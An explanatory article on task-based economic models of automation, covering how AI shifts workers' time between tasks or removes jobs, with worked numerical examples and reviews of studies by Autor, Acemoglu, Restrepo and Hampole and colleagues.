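# Task-based models of automation: when AI changes how workers spend their time and when it removes jobs

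## What does it mean to automate a task instead of a job?

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people used to do. Economists who study it usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask which of them a new technology can take over. It rarely takes over all of them. When it takes over some, the worker's day changes, and the worker may or may not lose the job. Since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, much of this research has been about generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request.

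A task is a unit of work activity that produces output, such as drafting a report or reconciling an account. A job is the set of tasks that one person does for an employer or in self-employment. This definition of a job is close to one from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, that appears in the glossary of Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training. An occupation is a group of similar jobs. Eurostat's *International standard classification of occupations (ISCO)* (2024) explains that statisticians sort jobs into occupations by their tasks and duties. An entry like "accountant" in the employment figures therefore already describes a set of tasks, but only roughly, because two accountants under the same code may spend their weeks quite differently.

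### A 40-hour week

Suppose a worker spends a 40-hour week on four tasks: 10 hours drafting documents, 10 analysing data, 12 meeting clients and 8 on administration. The employer brings in an AI system that writes drafts, and the worker's drafting time falls from 10 hours to 4, which frees 6 hours. The worker spends 1 of the remaining 4 hours writing prompts (instructions for the AI) and 3 checking and correcting its drafts.

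The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what economists mean when they say that AI has automated a task. The software now does the writing, which used to take a person ten hours a week. The person instead spends four hours on two new tasks, prompting the AI and checking its work, and the other 30 hours of the week are unchanged. Whether the job is safe depends on what happens to the six hours saved.

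### Why economists count tasks

Older models of the economy had two main inputs, labour and capital (machines, buildings, software), each with a fixed role. Later versions split labour into more and less educated workers. By the 1990s, economists using these models had to explain why firms and industries that took up computers also tended strongly to employ more college graduates. They called this pattern skill-biased technical change. In response to the complaint that the phrase labels the correlation without explaining it, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) asked in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* what computers do that makes graduates more useful.

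"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) describes work from a "machine's-eye" view, as a series of tasks like moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy, and classifies each task by whether a computer could do it. Computers at the time followed explicit rules, so they could take over routine tasks, which can be written out in full as instructions. They could not take over nonroutine tasks, because people can do these without being able to state the rules. In 2003, nonroutine tasks included reading a scrawled cheque and making a persuasive argument. In the model, cheaper computers replace people in routine tasks and make nonroutine tasks more valuable, much as a better literature search improves a lawyer's research.

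A machine can take over a task without doing it the way a person would or doing everything the person does. Autor and colleagues point out that cash machines took over many of a bank teller's functions, although the machines cannot verify a signature or chat while counting out the change. Some occupations have kept their names while the work changed. *AI and jobs*, a review of the field by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), cites tellers, who went on to do more customer service and less cash handling, and radiologists, who moved from reading films toward planning interventions.

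Autor and colleagues matched task descriptions from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a US government catalogue of jobs, to census and survey records of workers from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, Americans did less routine work and more analytic and interactive work, and the shift was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. By their estimate, changes in tasks could explain 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations whose names stayed the same, which an economist would miss by counting only how many people held each kind of job. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, go further and describe the move away from routine work as happening overwhelmingly within occupations and industries.

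Acemoglu and Autor (2011) generalized the idea in a model that most later work starts from. In their model, workers with low, medium or high skills can do a given task, as can machines, and firms assign it to whichever does it most cheaply. This separates the skills a worker has from the tasks that need doing, so who or what does a task can change when prices or technology change. These two papers are the usual starting points for the task approach, although del Rio-Chanona and colleagues trace it back to a 1998 paper by Zeira.

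The distinction between routine and nonroutine work has held up less well than the idea of counting tasks. Generative AI learns patterns from examples without anyone writing out the rules, so it can now do much of what counted as nonroutine in 2003, including the drafting in the 40-hour example. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues propose classifying tasks as simple or complex instead, based on how much knowledge and context they need, how clear the goal is and how much they depend on other tasks.

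In the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) notes that the difference between tasks and jobs doesn't matter if all workers are alike and tasks are independent of one another. A worker who loses one task then simply picks up another. The difference matters when people are good at different things, and it matters more when employers bundle tasks into jobs, because the same task then plays a different part in different jobs. Drafting takes up a quarter of the week in the example above, but it might be nearly all of someone else's job.

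### Exposure and adoption

Exposure is an estimate of how far a technology could do or speed up a task, or the tasks in a job, whether or not anyone uses it. Adoption is actual use. The widely reported lists of occupations "most exposed" to AI are based on exposure, not adoption.

Many researchers build exposure scores from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 18,796 tasks. They rate each task and then combine the ratings for each occupation, so the scores depend on how they weight the tasks. A widely used measure by Eloundou and colleagues (2024) gives full weight to a job's core tasks and half weight to the rest. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed on this measure, but estimate that those tasks take up 16% of the therapist's working time. The exposed tasks include planning treatments, keeping records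 and referring clients to other therapists. The time estimate is rough because it rests partly on a language model's rankings of which tasks take longer, but the gap is large. Weighting by time also changed 11 of the 25 occupations at the top of the exposure ranking, and moved the top of the list away from clerical work and toward analytical roles.

Even a perfect measure of exposed time would overstate the time saved. In the 40-hour example, drafting takes 25% of the week, but AI frees only 15% of the week because prompting and checking take the other 10%.

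Exposure scores are also a poor guide to whether firms will use the technology. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticise them for measuring what is feasible while leaving out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine how fast adoption happens. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) found that exposure strongly predicts which workers use generative AI, yet only 12% of workers across 35 European countries used it for their jobs in 2024. Adoption can also have different effects that a single exposure score cannot distinguish. Autor contrasts ride-hailing, where drivers remained but no longer needed expertise, with accounting, where technology removed supporting tasks but the expertise remained.

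Many studies of AI at work use data that end in 2024, and the tools have improved a lot since. As of late 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on a computer with little supervision) can fill in forms, update customer records, research a question online, draft a summary, analyse data and test software, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest models are close to human experts on most intellectual tasks done at a computer, though gaps remain, and that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

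The three hours of checking in the example are still realistic. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested the leading models on the regular work of staff at Epoch AI, a research group. The best two met 65% of the criteria the group applies to its employees, and a person still had to find and fix the mistakes. The models did better on well-defined work like coding than on open-ended work that called for judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and again none met the employee standard. A model did meet the standard on one task, making basic charts. Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

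### Where the six hours can go

Economists call the quantity that changes in response to a technology the "margin of adjustment". It may be the mix of tasks within jobs, the hours people work, their pay or the number of jobs. The six free hours in the example could lead to a change in any of these.

The worker might spend the six hours saved each week on tasks the job already had, such as meeting with clients, or on new ones, such as writing a regular briefing that nobody had time for before. Or the work week might shrink from 40 hours to 34. Weekly pay would then fall by 15% if the hourly rate stayed the same. Keeping weekly pay the same would require raising the hourly rate by almost 18%.

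The fourth outcome is visible only across the employer's whole workforce. If the employer has 20 such workers, AI frees 20 × 6 = 120 hours a week. That equals three 40-hour jobs, so 17 people can now do the same work. The employer could lay off three people, or wait for three to leave and not replace them.

| Hours per worker per week | Before AI | More of existing tasks | New activities | Shorter week | Fewer workers |
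|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting (with AI: prompting and checking) | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.7 |
| Analysing data | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11.8 |
| Meeting clients | 12 | 18 | 12 | 12 | 14.1 |
| Administration | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9.4 |
| New activities | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total hours | 40 | 40 | 40 | 34 | 40 |
| Workers employed | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 17 |

If workers spend the saved hours on existing tasks or new activities, the number of jobs and the length of the working week stay the same. A shorter week also keeps all 20 people in work, but the employer then uses the same hours of labour as it would with 17 full-time staff.

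The last column is easy to misread. Once three workers have gone, the other 17 take over their clients, data and paperwork, and each spends 14.1 hours a week with clients instead of 12. If a researcher asked them how AI had changed their work, they would say that they draft less and see clients more. Workers who had put their free hours into client meetings, with no jobs lost, would say much the same, so the researcher would have to count the staff to find that three jobs had disappeared.

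Automation can also change workers' tasks and remove jobs at the same time. Suppose each of the 20 workers spends four of the six hours on extra client meetings. That leaves two hours per worker, or 40 in total, so the employer cuts one job and handles the larger workload with the remaining 19 people.

Henseke expects the changes inside jobs to come first. In this account, a worker who adopts a tool that takes over some tasks can, in the short run, drop those tasks and spend the time on other activities. The worker can also absorb the saved time into a rearranged set of tasks that includes new ones, such as writing prompts, judging and reworking the output, and fitting it into later stages of the work. In the 40-hour example, some of this absorbing has already happened, since four of the ten hours that drafting used to take now go to prompting and checking, which leaves six hours free.

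Both of Henseke's options keep the worker in the job, so Henseke focuses on changes in the mix of work within jobs rather than in the number of jobs, and argues that workers should be able to see these changes before they appear in aggregate statistics. The argument is limited to the short run because the two options describe what workers do while they still have the same job and hours, and an employer may later cut either. It is also still a prediction that workers will see the changes first. In survey data gathered mostly in the first half of 2024, Henseke could not detect any effect of AI use on the tasks that workers reported.

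## How does the task model turn automation into more or less demand for labour?

The employer in the 40-hour example could cut three jobs or keep all 20 workers busy. Economists usually study that choice across the whole economy with a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which builds on one by Acemoglu and Autor. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) applied it to AI four years before ChatGPT. The version below follows *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024), which also contains a much-disputed forecast.

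### A line of tasks

The task model lines up every task in the economy by how large an advantage people have over machines at it, and gives each task a position z between 0 and N. As in Acemoglu and Autor's model, firms assign each task to labour or capital (which here includes AI), whichever is cheaper.

The cost of one unit of a task is the hourly cost of the worker or machine divided by the units produced in an hour. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes 10 insurance claims, so each claim costs $3. Software that costs $20 an hour and handles 5 claims costs $4 a claim, so the insurer keeps the clerk on the task. If a new version handles 10 claims an hour for the same $20, the cost falls to $2 a claim and the insurer switches to the software.

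Because the line runs in order of advantage, capital does every task below a single threshold, I, and people do every task above it. Automation raises I. New tasks, which people do better than machines, raise N, the top end of the line.

When more tasks are automated (I rises), people lose tasks and demand for their labour falls, which is the displacement effect. But firms automate to save money, and cheaper production raises output, which raises demand for people in the tasks they still do. This is the productivity effect. Labour demand also rises when new tasks appear at the top of the task range, which is the reinstatement effect.

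A simple identity connects the three:

wage bill = labour's share of output × output

The wage bill, which is the total pay of all workers, equals output multiplied by labour's share of output. This is true by definition, but it separates the effects. Displacement lowers labour's share, reinstatement raises it, and the productivity effect works through output. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, conclude that automation always lowers labour's share, even when it raises productivity, and that new tasks always raise it. After automation, the wage bill can rise or fall, depending on how much output grows.

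### A hundred tasks

Suppose the economy produces $100 of output using 100 tasks, and firms always divide their spending equally among the tasks, whatever happens to prices. People do 60 of the tasks and machines do 40, so labour's share of output is 60%, or $60. If AI then takes over 6 of the 60, labour's share falls to 54%. Output would have to rise to $111.1 (60 ÷ 0.54) to keep the wage bill at $60, so workers as a group earn more than before only if output grows by more than about 11%.

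Output rises more the cheaper the machine is. If AI does the six tasks for 30% less than people did, it saves 1.8% of all spending, because those tasks account for 6% of it. Acemoglu reports that experts estimate about the same 30% saving in labour costs from industrial robots. Firms also buy more of the cheaper tasks, which brings the gain in output to about 2.2% (1 ÷ 0.7^0.06 = 1.022). The wage bill is then 54% of 102.2, or 55.2, a fall of 8%. For the wage bill to break even, AI would have to do the six tasks for about 83% less than people did.

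If 3 new tasks for people replace 3 that capital did, people have 57 tasks, labour's share is 57%, and output only has to rise by a little over 5% to make up the loss. If the new tasks don't themselves raise output, the wage bill is 57% of 102.2, or 58.2, which is 3% lower than at the start. With 6 new tasks, labour's share would be back at 60% and workers would get their full share of the 2% gain.

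| | Tasks people do | Labour's share | Output | Wage bill | Change in wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 60% | 100 | 60 | |
| AI takes 6 tasks | 54 | 54% | 102.2 | 55.2 | −8% |
| The same, plus 3 new tasks for people | 57 | 57% | 102.2 | 58.2 | −3% |
| AI takes 6 tasks and capital grows freely | 54 | 54% | 115.6 | 62.4 | +4% |

The 8% fall in the last row assumes that total spending and the prices of labour and machines stay the same. If the economy cannot add any machines, firms compete for the existing ones, machines become more expensive, and the wage bill falls by about 9%. But if firms can get as many machines as they like at the old price, they invest until the economy has a third more capital, output rises by almost 16%, and the wage bill rises by 4%. Acemoglu proves more generally that automation raises wages if the cost of capital stays constant, and may lower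 them if it rises. Economists who accept the same model and the same 30% saving can therefore disagree about whether workers gain, because they disagree about investment.

Equal spending on every task is also a simplification. Economists more often assume that tasks are complements, meaning that firms need all of them and cannot easily replace one with more of another. Spending on a task then falls when the task gets cheaper. With the elasticity of substitution that Acemoglu uses (0.5, where equal spending implies 1), the wage bill in the second row falls by 7% instead of 8%.

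Complementarity matters more when AI helps people with tasks that they keep. Higher productivity pushes their pay up, but if they produce more of something that firms don't need much more of, its price drops, which pushes their pay down. Acemoglu calculates that at realistic parameter values the two effects roughly cancel out.

A fall in the wage bill could mean lower pay, fewer people in work or both. Acemoglu's version fixes the supply of labour, so only wages change. *Automation* (2023), Restrepo's review of the field, uses a version in which people work less when wages fall, so employment falls too.

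### So-so automation

The displacement in the example is the same however much cheaper AI is than people. Once AI takes the six tasks, labour's share is 54%. The size of the cost saving affects only the gain in output. If AI does the tasks for 5% less instead of 30% less, output rises by 0.3% and the wage bill falls by almost 10%.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when the technology is good enough to replace people but not good enough to save much money. A mediocre machine can therefore be worse for workers than an excellent one, provided that firms adopt it. Firms have a reason to do so even if it saves them only 5%.

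According to Restrepo, automation lowers the real wages of a particular group of workers only if the savings are small and the workers find it hard to move to other tasks. If they can move easily, they spread the loss across everyone who competes for the same work, and all wages rise a little. If the savings are large, growth in output makes up for the lost tasks. These conditions apply in the long run, when firms can buy capital at a constant price, as in the last row of the table. Average wages rise in that row, but workers who did the six tasks and can do nothing else may still lose.

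Some improvements in technology displace no workers. For example, replacing an old crane with a faster one makes an already automated task cheaper, and in Restrepo's model all workers can benefit.

### American labour demand since 1947

In the 2019 article, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the model to break down the growth of US labour demand. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced labour demand by about 0.48% a year, and reinstatement raised it by about 0.47%. Machines took over workers' tasks throughout this period, but new tasks made up for nearly all of the loss, and labour demand grew with productivity.

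Between 1987 and 2017, displacement sped up to about 0.70% a year, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement slowed to about 0.35%. The difference adds up to a loss of about 10% over thirty years. Productivity also grew more slowly, so output growth did less to offset the loss.

Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred these numbers from labour's share of each industry's income, not from a count of tasks. After allowing for changes in the prices of labour and capital, they treated a fall in that share over a five-year window as displacement and a rise as reinstatement. If an industry automated some tasks and created others in the same five years, the estimates would include only the difference, so both effects were probably larger than estimated. The estimates could also include the effects of anything else that changed labour's share, such as a change in companies' market power.

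Studies that measure the machines directly have similar findings. Restrepo reports that, in his work with Acemoglu on American industries, going from no robots to 10 per thousand workers raised an industry's value added (its output minus the inputs it bought) by 12.5% and cut its employment by 6.25%. In another of their studies, robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery such as self-checkouts explained half of the decline in labour's share across US industries from 1987 to 2016.

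Studies of individual firms often find that those that automate tend to hire more than their competitors. According to Restrepo, the task model predicts this, because a firm with lower costs takes customers from its rivals. Those rivals may then cut jobs, so hiring at the automating firm doesn't show whether total employment rises or falls. Comparisons between industries have the same weakness, since spending can move from one industry to another.

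### Acemoglu's forecast for AI

If the productivity effect decides whether workers gain from automation, a productivity forecast is also partly a forecast of labour demand. Acemoglu's productivity forecast, which appeared in print in 2025, is among the lowest. It relies on Hulten's theorem, under which, for small changes, the gain in total factor productivity (TFP, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) equals the share of GDP in the affected tasks times the average cost saving in them.

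Acemoglu starts from the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, which imply that 20% of US work, weighted by pay, is exposed to AI. He assumes that firms can profitably use AI for 23% of that work within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. In two experiments, ChatGPT made writing tasks 40% faster and an AI assistant made customer service staff 14% faster. Acemoglu uses the average, 27%, as the saving in labour costs on the affected tasks. Labour is a little over half of costs in the relevant industries, so the overall cost saving on those tasks is 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain in total factor productivity of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

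Acemoglu then lowers the figure to 0.53% because about a quarter of the exposed work is tasks such as diagnosing or advising. Success in these tasks is hard to measure, so AI has less to learn from, and Acemoglu guesses a saving of only 7%. The corresponding GDP gains are 0.9% to 1.2%, or up to about 1.6% if firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation.

In terms of the identity, a TFP gain of 0.66% would make up for a fall in labour's share from 60% to 59.6% and no more. Acemoglu concludes that sizable wage rises are unlikely and that the gap between income from capital and income from labour will widen. Larger benefits for workers would have to come from new tasks. "I don't think we know those yet," Acemoglu says of them in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

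The assumption most open to challenge is that firms could profitably automate only 23% of the exposed tasks. That figure comes from a study of computer vision, and Acemoglu applies it to all AI because he has no other source, conceding that this is "not an innocuous step". If firms could profitably automate all the exposed tasks, the same formula would give a gain of 2.9%.

The 27% saving has held up better, at least for the tools researchers have tested, many of which are now out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts typical productivity gains at 15–30% in real workplaces and 20–60% in controlled studies.

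*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tries to allow for future improvements in AI models. It measures how much more productive people became with successive models and extrapolates the trend to an average gain of 175% on affected tasks. Multiplying that by a 19.9% share of tasks and a 57% labour share gives an overall productivity gain of 20% over ten years, thirty times Acemoglu's estimate. The larger gain per task accounts for a factor of about 6.5 in that gap. Another factor of 4.3 comes from counting every exposed task, including those that would be unprofitable to automate.

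The 20% is too high even if the trend continues, because it treats a 175% increase in output per hour as a 175% cost saving. Someone who produces 175% more per hour makes each unit for 64% less. Correcting this lowers the total to between 8% and 12%, depending on how much more of the cheaper work firms buy. Restoring the 23% restriction lowers it further, to between 2% and 3%, so the estimate depends heavily on which tasks firms find worth automating. Even this lower range is several times Acemoglu's number. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework with its own estimates of exposure and savings and projects a gain of 1.5% by 2035.

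Other objections concern what the formula leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews the four channels through which Acemoglu says AI could raise productivity. His forecast quantifies only two, automating tasks and helping people with tasks they keep. It omits improvements to tasks machines already do and any productivity gain from useful new tasks.

It also omits faster scientific research, because Acemoglu thought large advances there unlikely within ten years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can accelerate without limit even if some steps of research remain hard to automate, as long as the others are automated fast enough. It also cites Jones (2025), who expects the hard steps to hold back the rest. If the recent model is right, a formula for small changes to a fixed list of tasks is unsuitable.

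Acemoglu has argued that even 0.66% may be too high, since reorganising a firm around a new technology is slow and costly. Fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, which is evidence of slow adoption but predates ChatGPT. His argument about reorganisation doesn't depend on that figure, and he still makes it. In a July 2026 essay, published in Chinese translation by Huxiu as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he predicts that AI will fully replace less than 5% of work over the next ten years. According to a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), he acknowledged in October 2026 that AI agents had arrived sooner than expected but said their adoption in production was still slow. The remaining disagreement is therefore largely about adoption.

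### Whose tasks are they?

The basic model assigns each task to labour or capital, but it doesn't represent how a worker divides the day. It treats labour as a quantity spread over the tasks above the threshold, so when six tasks are automated, the same labour covers the other 54. Restrepo adds occupations by treating each one as a bundle of tasks. This shows that demand falls most for occupations whose tasks machines can do, but not what any one person does with the hours that AI saves.

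In the hundred-task example, suppose 60 people do the 60 human tasks, each of which takes the same amount of labour, and AI then takes over six of them. If each person specialises in one task, six people are left with nothing to do and the other 54 do the same work as before. If everyone splits their time equally across all 60 tasks, AI frees four hours of each person's 40-hour week and no job disappears straight away. Labour's share falls from 60% to 54% in both cases.

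## Where does the freed time go, and when does that protect the job?

The workers in the hundred-task example did either one task or all 60, but most real workers do a handful. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) models such workers, who choose how to divide their time, and tests the model on publicly traded companies. In the model, an occupation loses fewer workers if AI is very good at one or two of its tasks than if AI is moderately useful for all of them.

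### Four layers of production

At the model's lowest layer, people and software together produce each task. Tasks combine into the output of an occupation, occupations into the output of a firm, and firms into the output of the economy. Each layer has an elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly buyers switch when relative prices change. An elasticity of 2 between software and labour means that if software gets 1% cheaper compared with labour, firms use about 2% more software relative to labour.

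| Layer | What it combines | Elasticity | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Labour and software | ν (nu) | 2 |
| Occupation | Tasks | ψ (psi) | 0.5 |
| Firm | Occupations | χ (chi) | 1 |
| Economy | Firms | θ (theta) | Not needed |

The model assumes that ν is larger than ψ. Software can write a draft in place of a person, but extra drafts are a poor replacement for a client meeting.

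AI arrives as a fall in the price of the software for a particular task, after allowing for quality:

change in log q(j) = −ε(j)

Here q(j) is the price of the software for task j, and ε(j) is the size of the improvement. An ε of 0.4 means the software gets 33% cheaper (e^−0.4 = 0.67). Every task has its own ε. A tool that files expense reports improves only one task in a job, while a customer service chatbot may affect nearly everything a call centre worker does.

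In this model, people and software share each task, whereas in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model each task goes entirely to one or the other. Hampole and colleagues show that the employment equation below keeps the same form if AI takes over small tasks completely.

### How workers divide the week

Each worker has a fixed amount of time and spends h(j) of it on task j. The labour this produces is

l(j) = α(j)^β × h(j)^(1−β)

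where α(j) is the importance of the task and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly extra time stops being useful. With β = 0.5, doubling the time on a task raises the labour that goes into it by only 41%. Workers therefore don't put the whole week into whichever task pays best.

The model gives each task its own wage, w(j). Few employees are paid by the task, so it is easier to think of w(j) as what work on that task is worth to the employer. A worker who wants to earn as much as possible divides the week like this:

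h(j) = α(j) w(j)^(1/β) ÷ the sum of α(k) w(k)^(1/β) over all tasks k

Suppose a worker spends 20 hours a week on drafting and 20 on meetings, each at a wage of 1. The wage for meetings then rises by a factor of 1.1, and the wage for drafting falls by the same factor, to 0.91. With β = 0.5, the worker moves to about 24 hours of meetings and 16 of drafting and earns 0.9% more than before. A worker who had to keep the 20–20 split would still earn 0.5% more, because 1.1 and 0.91 average slightly more than 1. About half of the gain comes from shifting hours from drafting to meetings.

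Workers also choose an occupation and an employer, based partly on pay and partly on taste. The number who choose a given position is proportional to total earnings there raised to the power ζ (zeta). With ζ = 2, a 1% fall in earnings leads about 2% of workers to go elsewhere. The model has no layoffs, so when demand for an occupation drops, pay drops and people leave.

### Mean exposure and concentration

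Hampole and colleagues summarise a technology's effect on an occupation with two numbers. Mean exposure, m, is the average of ε(j) over the occupation's tasks, weighted by importance. Concentration, C, is the variance of ε(j), the weighted average of (ε(j) − m)². It is zero if AI improves every task equally, and it grows as the improvement is concentrated in fewer tasks.

For small improvements, the change in employment is approximately

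change in log employment ≈ ζ η_m m + (ζ ÷ 2β) η_o² C + effect of the firm's growth + effect of the whole economy's growth

with

η_m = −s(ν − χ) ÷ [ζ + νs + χ(1 − s)]

η_o = −sβ(ν − ψ) ÷ [(1 − β) + β(νs + ψ(1 − s))]

where s is capital's share of the cost of a task.

The sign of η_m depends on ν − χ. Cheaper software replaces people within a task, and a larger ν strengthens this effect. It also makes the occupation's output cheaper, so the firm wants more of it, and a larger χ strengthens that effect. Mean exposure therefore lowers employment if ν is larger than χ, and would raise it if χ were larger.

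The other coefficient, η_o, measures how far the wage for a task falls, relative to the wages for the worker's other tasks, when the software for that task improves. The equation squares η_o, so concentrating the improvements in fewer tasks always helps the worker. Uneven improvements leave some tasks worth more than others, so the worker can shift time to the better ones, whereas even improvements leave no better task to shift to.

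The firm's growth is a productivity effect at the level of one company. Higher productivity raises the firm's demand for all its occupations if θ is larger than χ, meaning that customers switch between firms more readily than a firm switches between occupations.

A further equation predicts where the time goes:

change in log h(j) ≈ (η_o ÷ β) × (ε(j) − m)

Since η_o is negative, workers spend less time on tasks that AI improves more than average and more time on the rest.

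### Two tasks, worked through

For an occupation with two equally important tasks, s = 0.3, ζ = 2, β = 0.5 and the elasticities in the table above, η_m = −0.3 ÷ 3.3 = −0.091 and η_o = −0.225 ÷ 0.975 = −0.231. The firm and the economy don't grow.

Suppose AI improves both tasks by 0.2, or improves one by 0.4 and the other not at all. The mean improvement is 0.2 in both cases. In the uneven case, each task's improvement is 0.2 away from the mean, so C = 0.2² = 0.04.

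| | Both tasks improve (0.2, 0.2) | One task improves (0.4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean exposure, m | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Concentration, C | 0 | 0.04 |
| Effect of mean exposure on employment | −3.6% | −3.6% |
| Effect of concentration on employment | 0 | +0.4% |
| Change in employment | −3.6% | −3.2% |
| Change in time on the first task | 0 | −9% |

In the uneven case, a worker who used to spend 20 hours on each task now spends about 18 on the one AI improved and 22 on the other. Concentration protects the job only slightly, cancelling about an eighth of the loss.

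Even that is too generous, because the equation is an approximation that leaves out some effects of a similar size. A numerical solution of the full model, with the same parameters, gives employment losses of 3.78% and 3.65%. The protection becomes substantial only when the improvements are large:

| Mean exposure | Fall in software price, both tasks | Change in employment | Fall in software price, one task only | Change in employment |
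|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18% | −3.8% | 33% | −3.6% |
| 1 | 63% | −21% | 86% | −14% |
| 2 | 86% | −44% | 98% | −14% |
| Software becomes free | 100% | −100% | 100% | −7% |

Employment keeps falling until nobody is left when software improves both tasks, but when it improves only one, the job loss levels off and then shrinks. Once the improved task costs almost nothing, the firm spends nearly all its money on the other task, where people still do most of the work.

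Employment never returns to its starting level with these numbers, but it can with others. Hampole and colleagues use χ = 2 and ν = 3 in their two-task illustration. With those values, the firm buys much more of the occupation's output as it gets cheaper, and a large enough improvement concentrated in one task can raise employment.

In the approximate equation, a lower β protects the job less, even though it makes it easier to move time between tasks. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 halves the benefit of concentration to 0.2 points, and raising it towards 1, where workers cannot move their time at all, doubles the benefit to 0.9 points. If time moves easily, the wages for different tasks stay close together, so workers have little to gain from choosing between them.

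Flexible time matters when AI takes over a task completely. In the full solution, free software for one of the two tasks cuts employment by 14% if workers cannot move their time, by 7% if β is 0.5, and not at all if time moves freely. For smaller improvements, though, finding that concentration raises employment would not prove that workers had shifted their time.

### Finding AI projects on résumés

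Companies rarely publish what they use AI for, but the employees who build the systems often describe them on LinkedIn. Hampole and colleagues searched a database of such profiles for AI projects and used a language model to extract about a million specific uses. They compared the wording of each use with the tasks in O\*NET. For example, one JPMorgan employee worked on forecasting risk and fraud in lending, and the closest match was the credit analyst's task of preparing reports on the risk of extending credit.

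The study counts a task as exposed to an AI use if the similarity of their wording is in the top 5% of all task-use pairs. The task's exposure at a firm depends on the share of the firm's AI uses that match it and on how many uses the firm has. From these scores, the study calculates the mean and concentration of exposure for each occupation at each firm. Accountants at JPMorgan and Walmart can therefore have different exposure, which is impossible with scores that rate each occupation once for the whole economy.

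Similar wording doesn't show whether AI replaces people in a task or helps them with it, so the study used job advertisements from 2010 to 2023 to compare tasks within the same occupation, firm and year. When a task's exposure was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher, demand for the skills tied to it fell by about 2% over five years. The fall was much larger for some of the most exposed tasks. In advertisements for claims adjusters, for example, the share of skills tied to verifying claims data fell by more than a quarter relative to their other tasks. The study concludes that AI mostly replaced labour in the tasks it matched.

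This is the study's closest measure of where time goes, but it is indirect. Job advertisements list what firms want from new recruits, not how existing staff spend their week. A firm may stop mentioning a skill because every applicant has it. The study also matches skills to tasks loosely, linking roughly 300 skills to a typical task. The prediction that workers spend fewer hours on exposed tasks therefore remains untested in these data.

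### Two banks and their universities

Firms that adopt AI are larger and more productive than others, and large firms tend to grow more slowly whether or not they use AI. Firms may also aim AI at occupations where they struggle to hire. A simple comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations would mix these influences with the effect of AI.

Hampole and colleagues get around this with an instrument, a source of differences in AI adoption that should have no other connection to a firm's growth. Their instrument is based on which universities a firm hires from. BNY Mellon and State Street are similar banks, but BNY Mellon has long hired from universities in and around Pennsylvania and New York, and State Street from universities in New England. If one group of universities later sends more of its graduates into AI work, the bank that hires from it can recruit AI staff more cheaply. They use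 firms' hiring patterns from 2005 to 2009 to predict how much AI each firm adopted between 2014 and 2023. They use the exposure of the same occupation at other firms to predict which occupations the AI affected.

Over five years, a one-standard-deviation increase in mean exposure lowered an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5%, while the same increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5%. An occupation one standard deviation above average on both would lose about 7% of its share, so concentration would cancel about half of the loss from exposure.

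That is a much larger offset than in the two-task example, although a standard deviation and a price fall are not comparable units. It also depends heavily on the instrument, without which the estimates are 6–9% for mean exposure and only 1–2% for concentration. The researchers attribute the gap to noise in their measures, which the instrument reduces. When they dropped the universities and firms with the most AI staff, along with the technology industries, the benefit of concentration fell to 4.4% in the strictest version of the test. The evidence is stronger for the direction of both effects than for the size of the protection.

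### Small net effects

AI adoption also made firms grow: a one-standard-deviation increase in adoption added 6.8 percentage points to a firm's employment growth over five years. The table combines this effect with those of mean exposure and concentration. Each figure is a percentage change in employment over five years compared with the average occupation. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

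| Occupation group | Mean exposure | Concentration | Employer's AI use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and financial | −9.8 | +5.9 | +1.7 | −2.2 |
| Architecture and engineering | −6.6 | +2.5 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Management | −2.1 | +1.4 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Office and administrative | +3.1 | −2.5 | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| Legal | +10.9 | −6.3 | +2.9 | +7.6 |
| Food preparation and serving | +13.3 | −6.4 | −11.4 | −4.6 |

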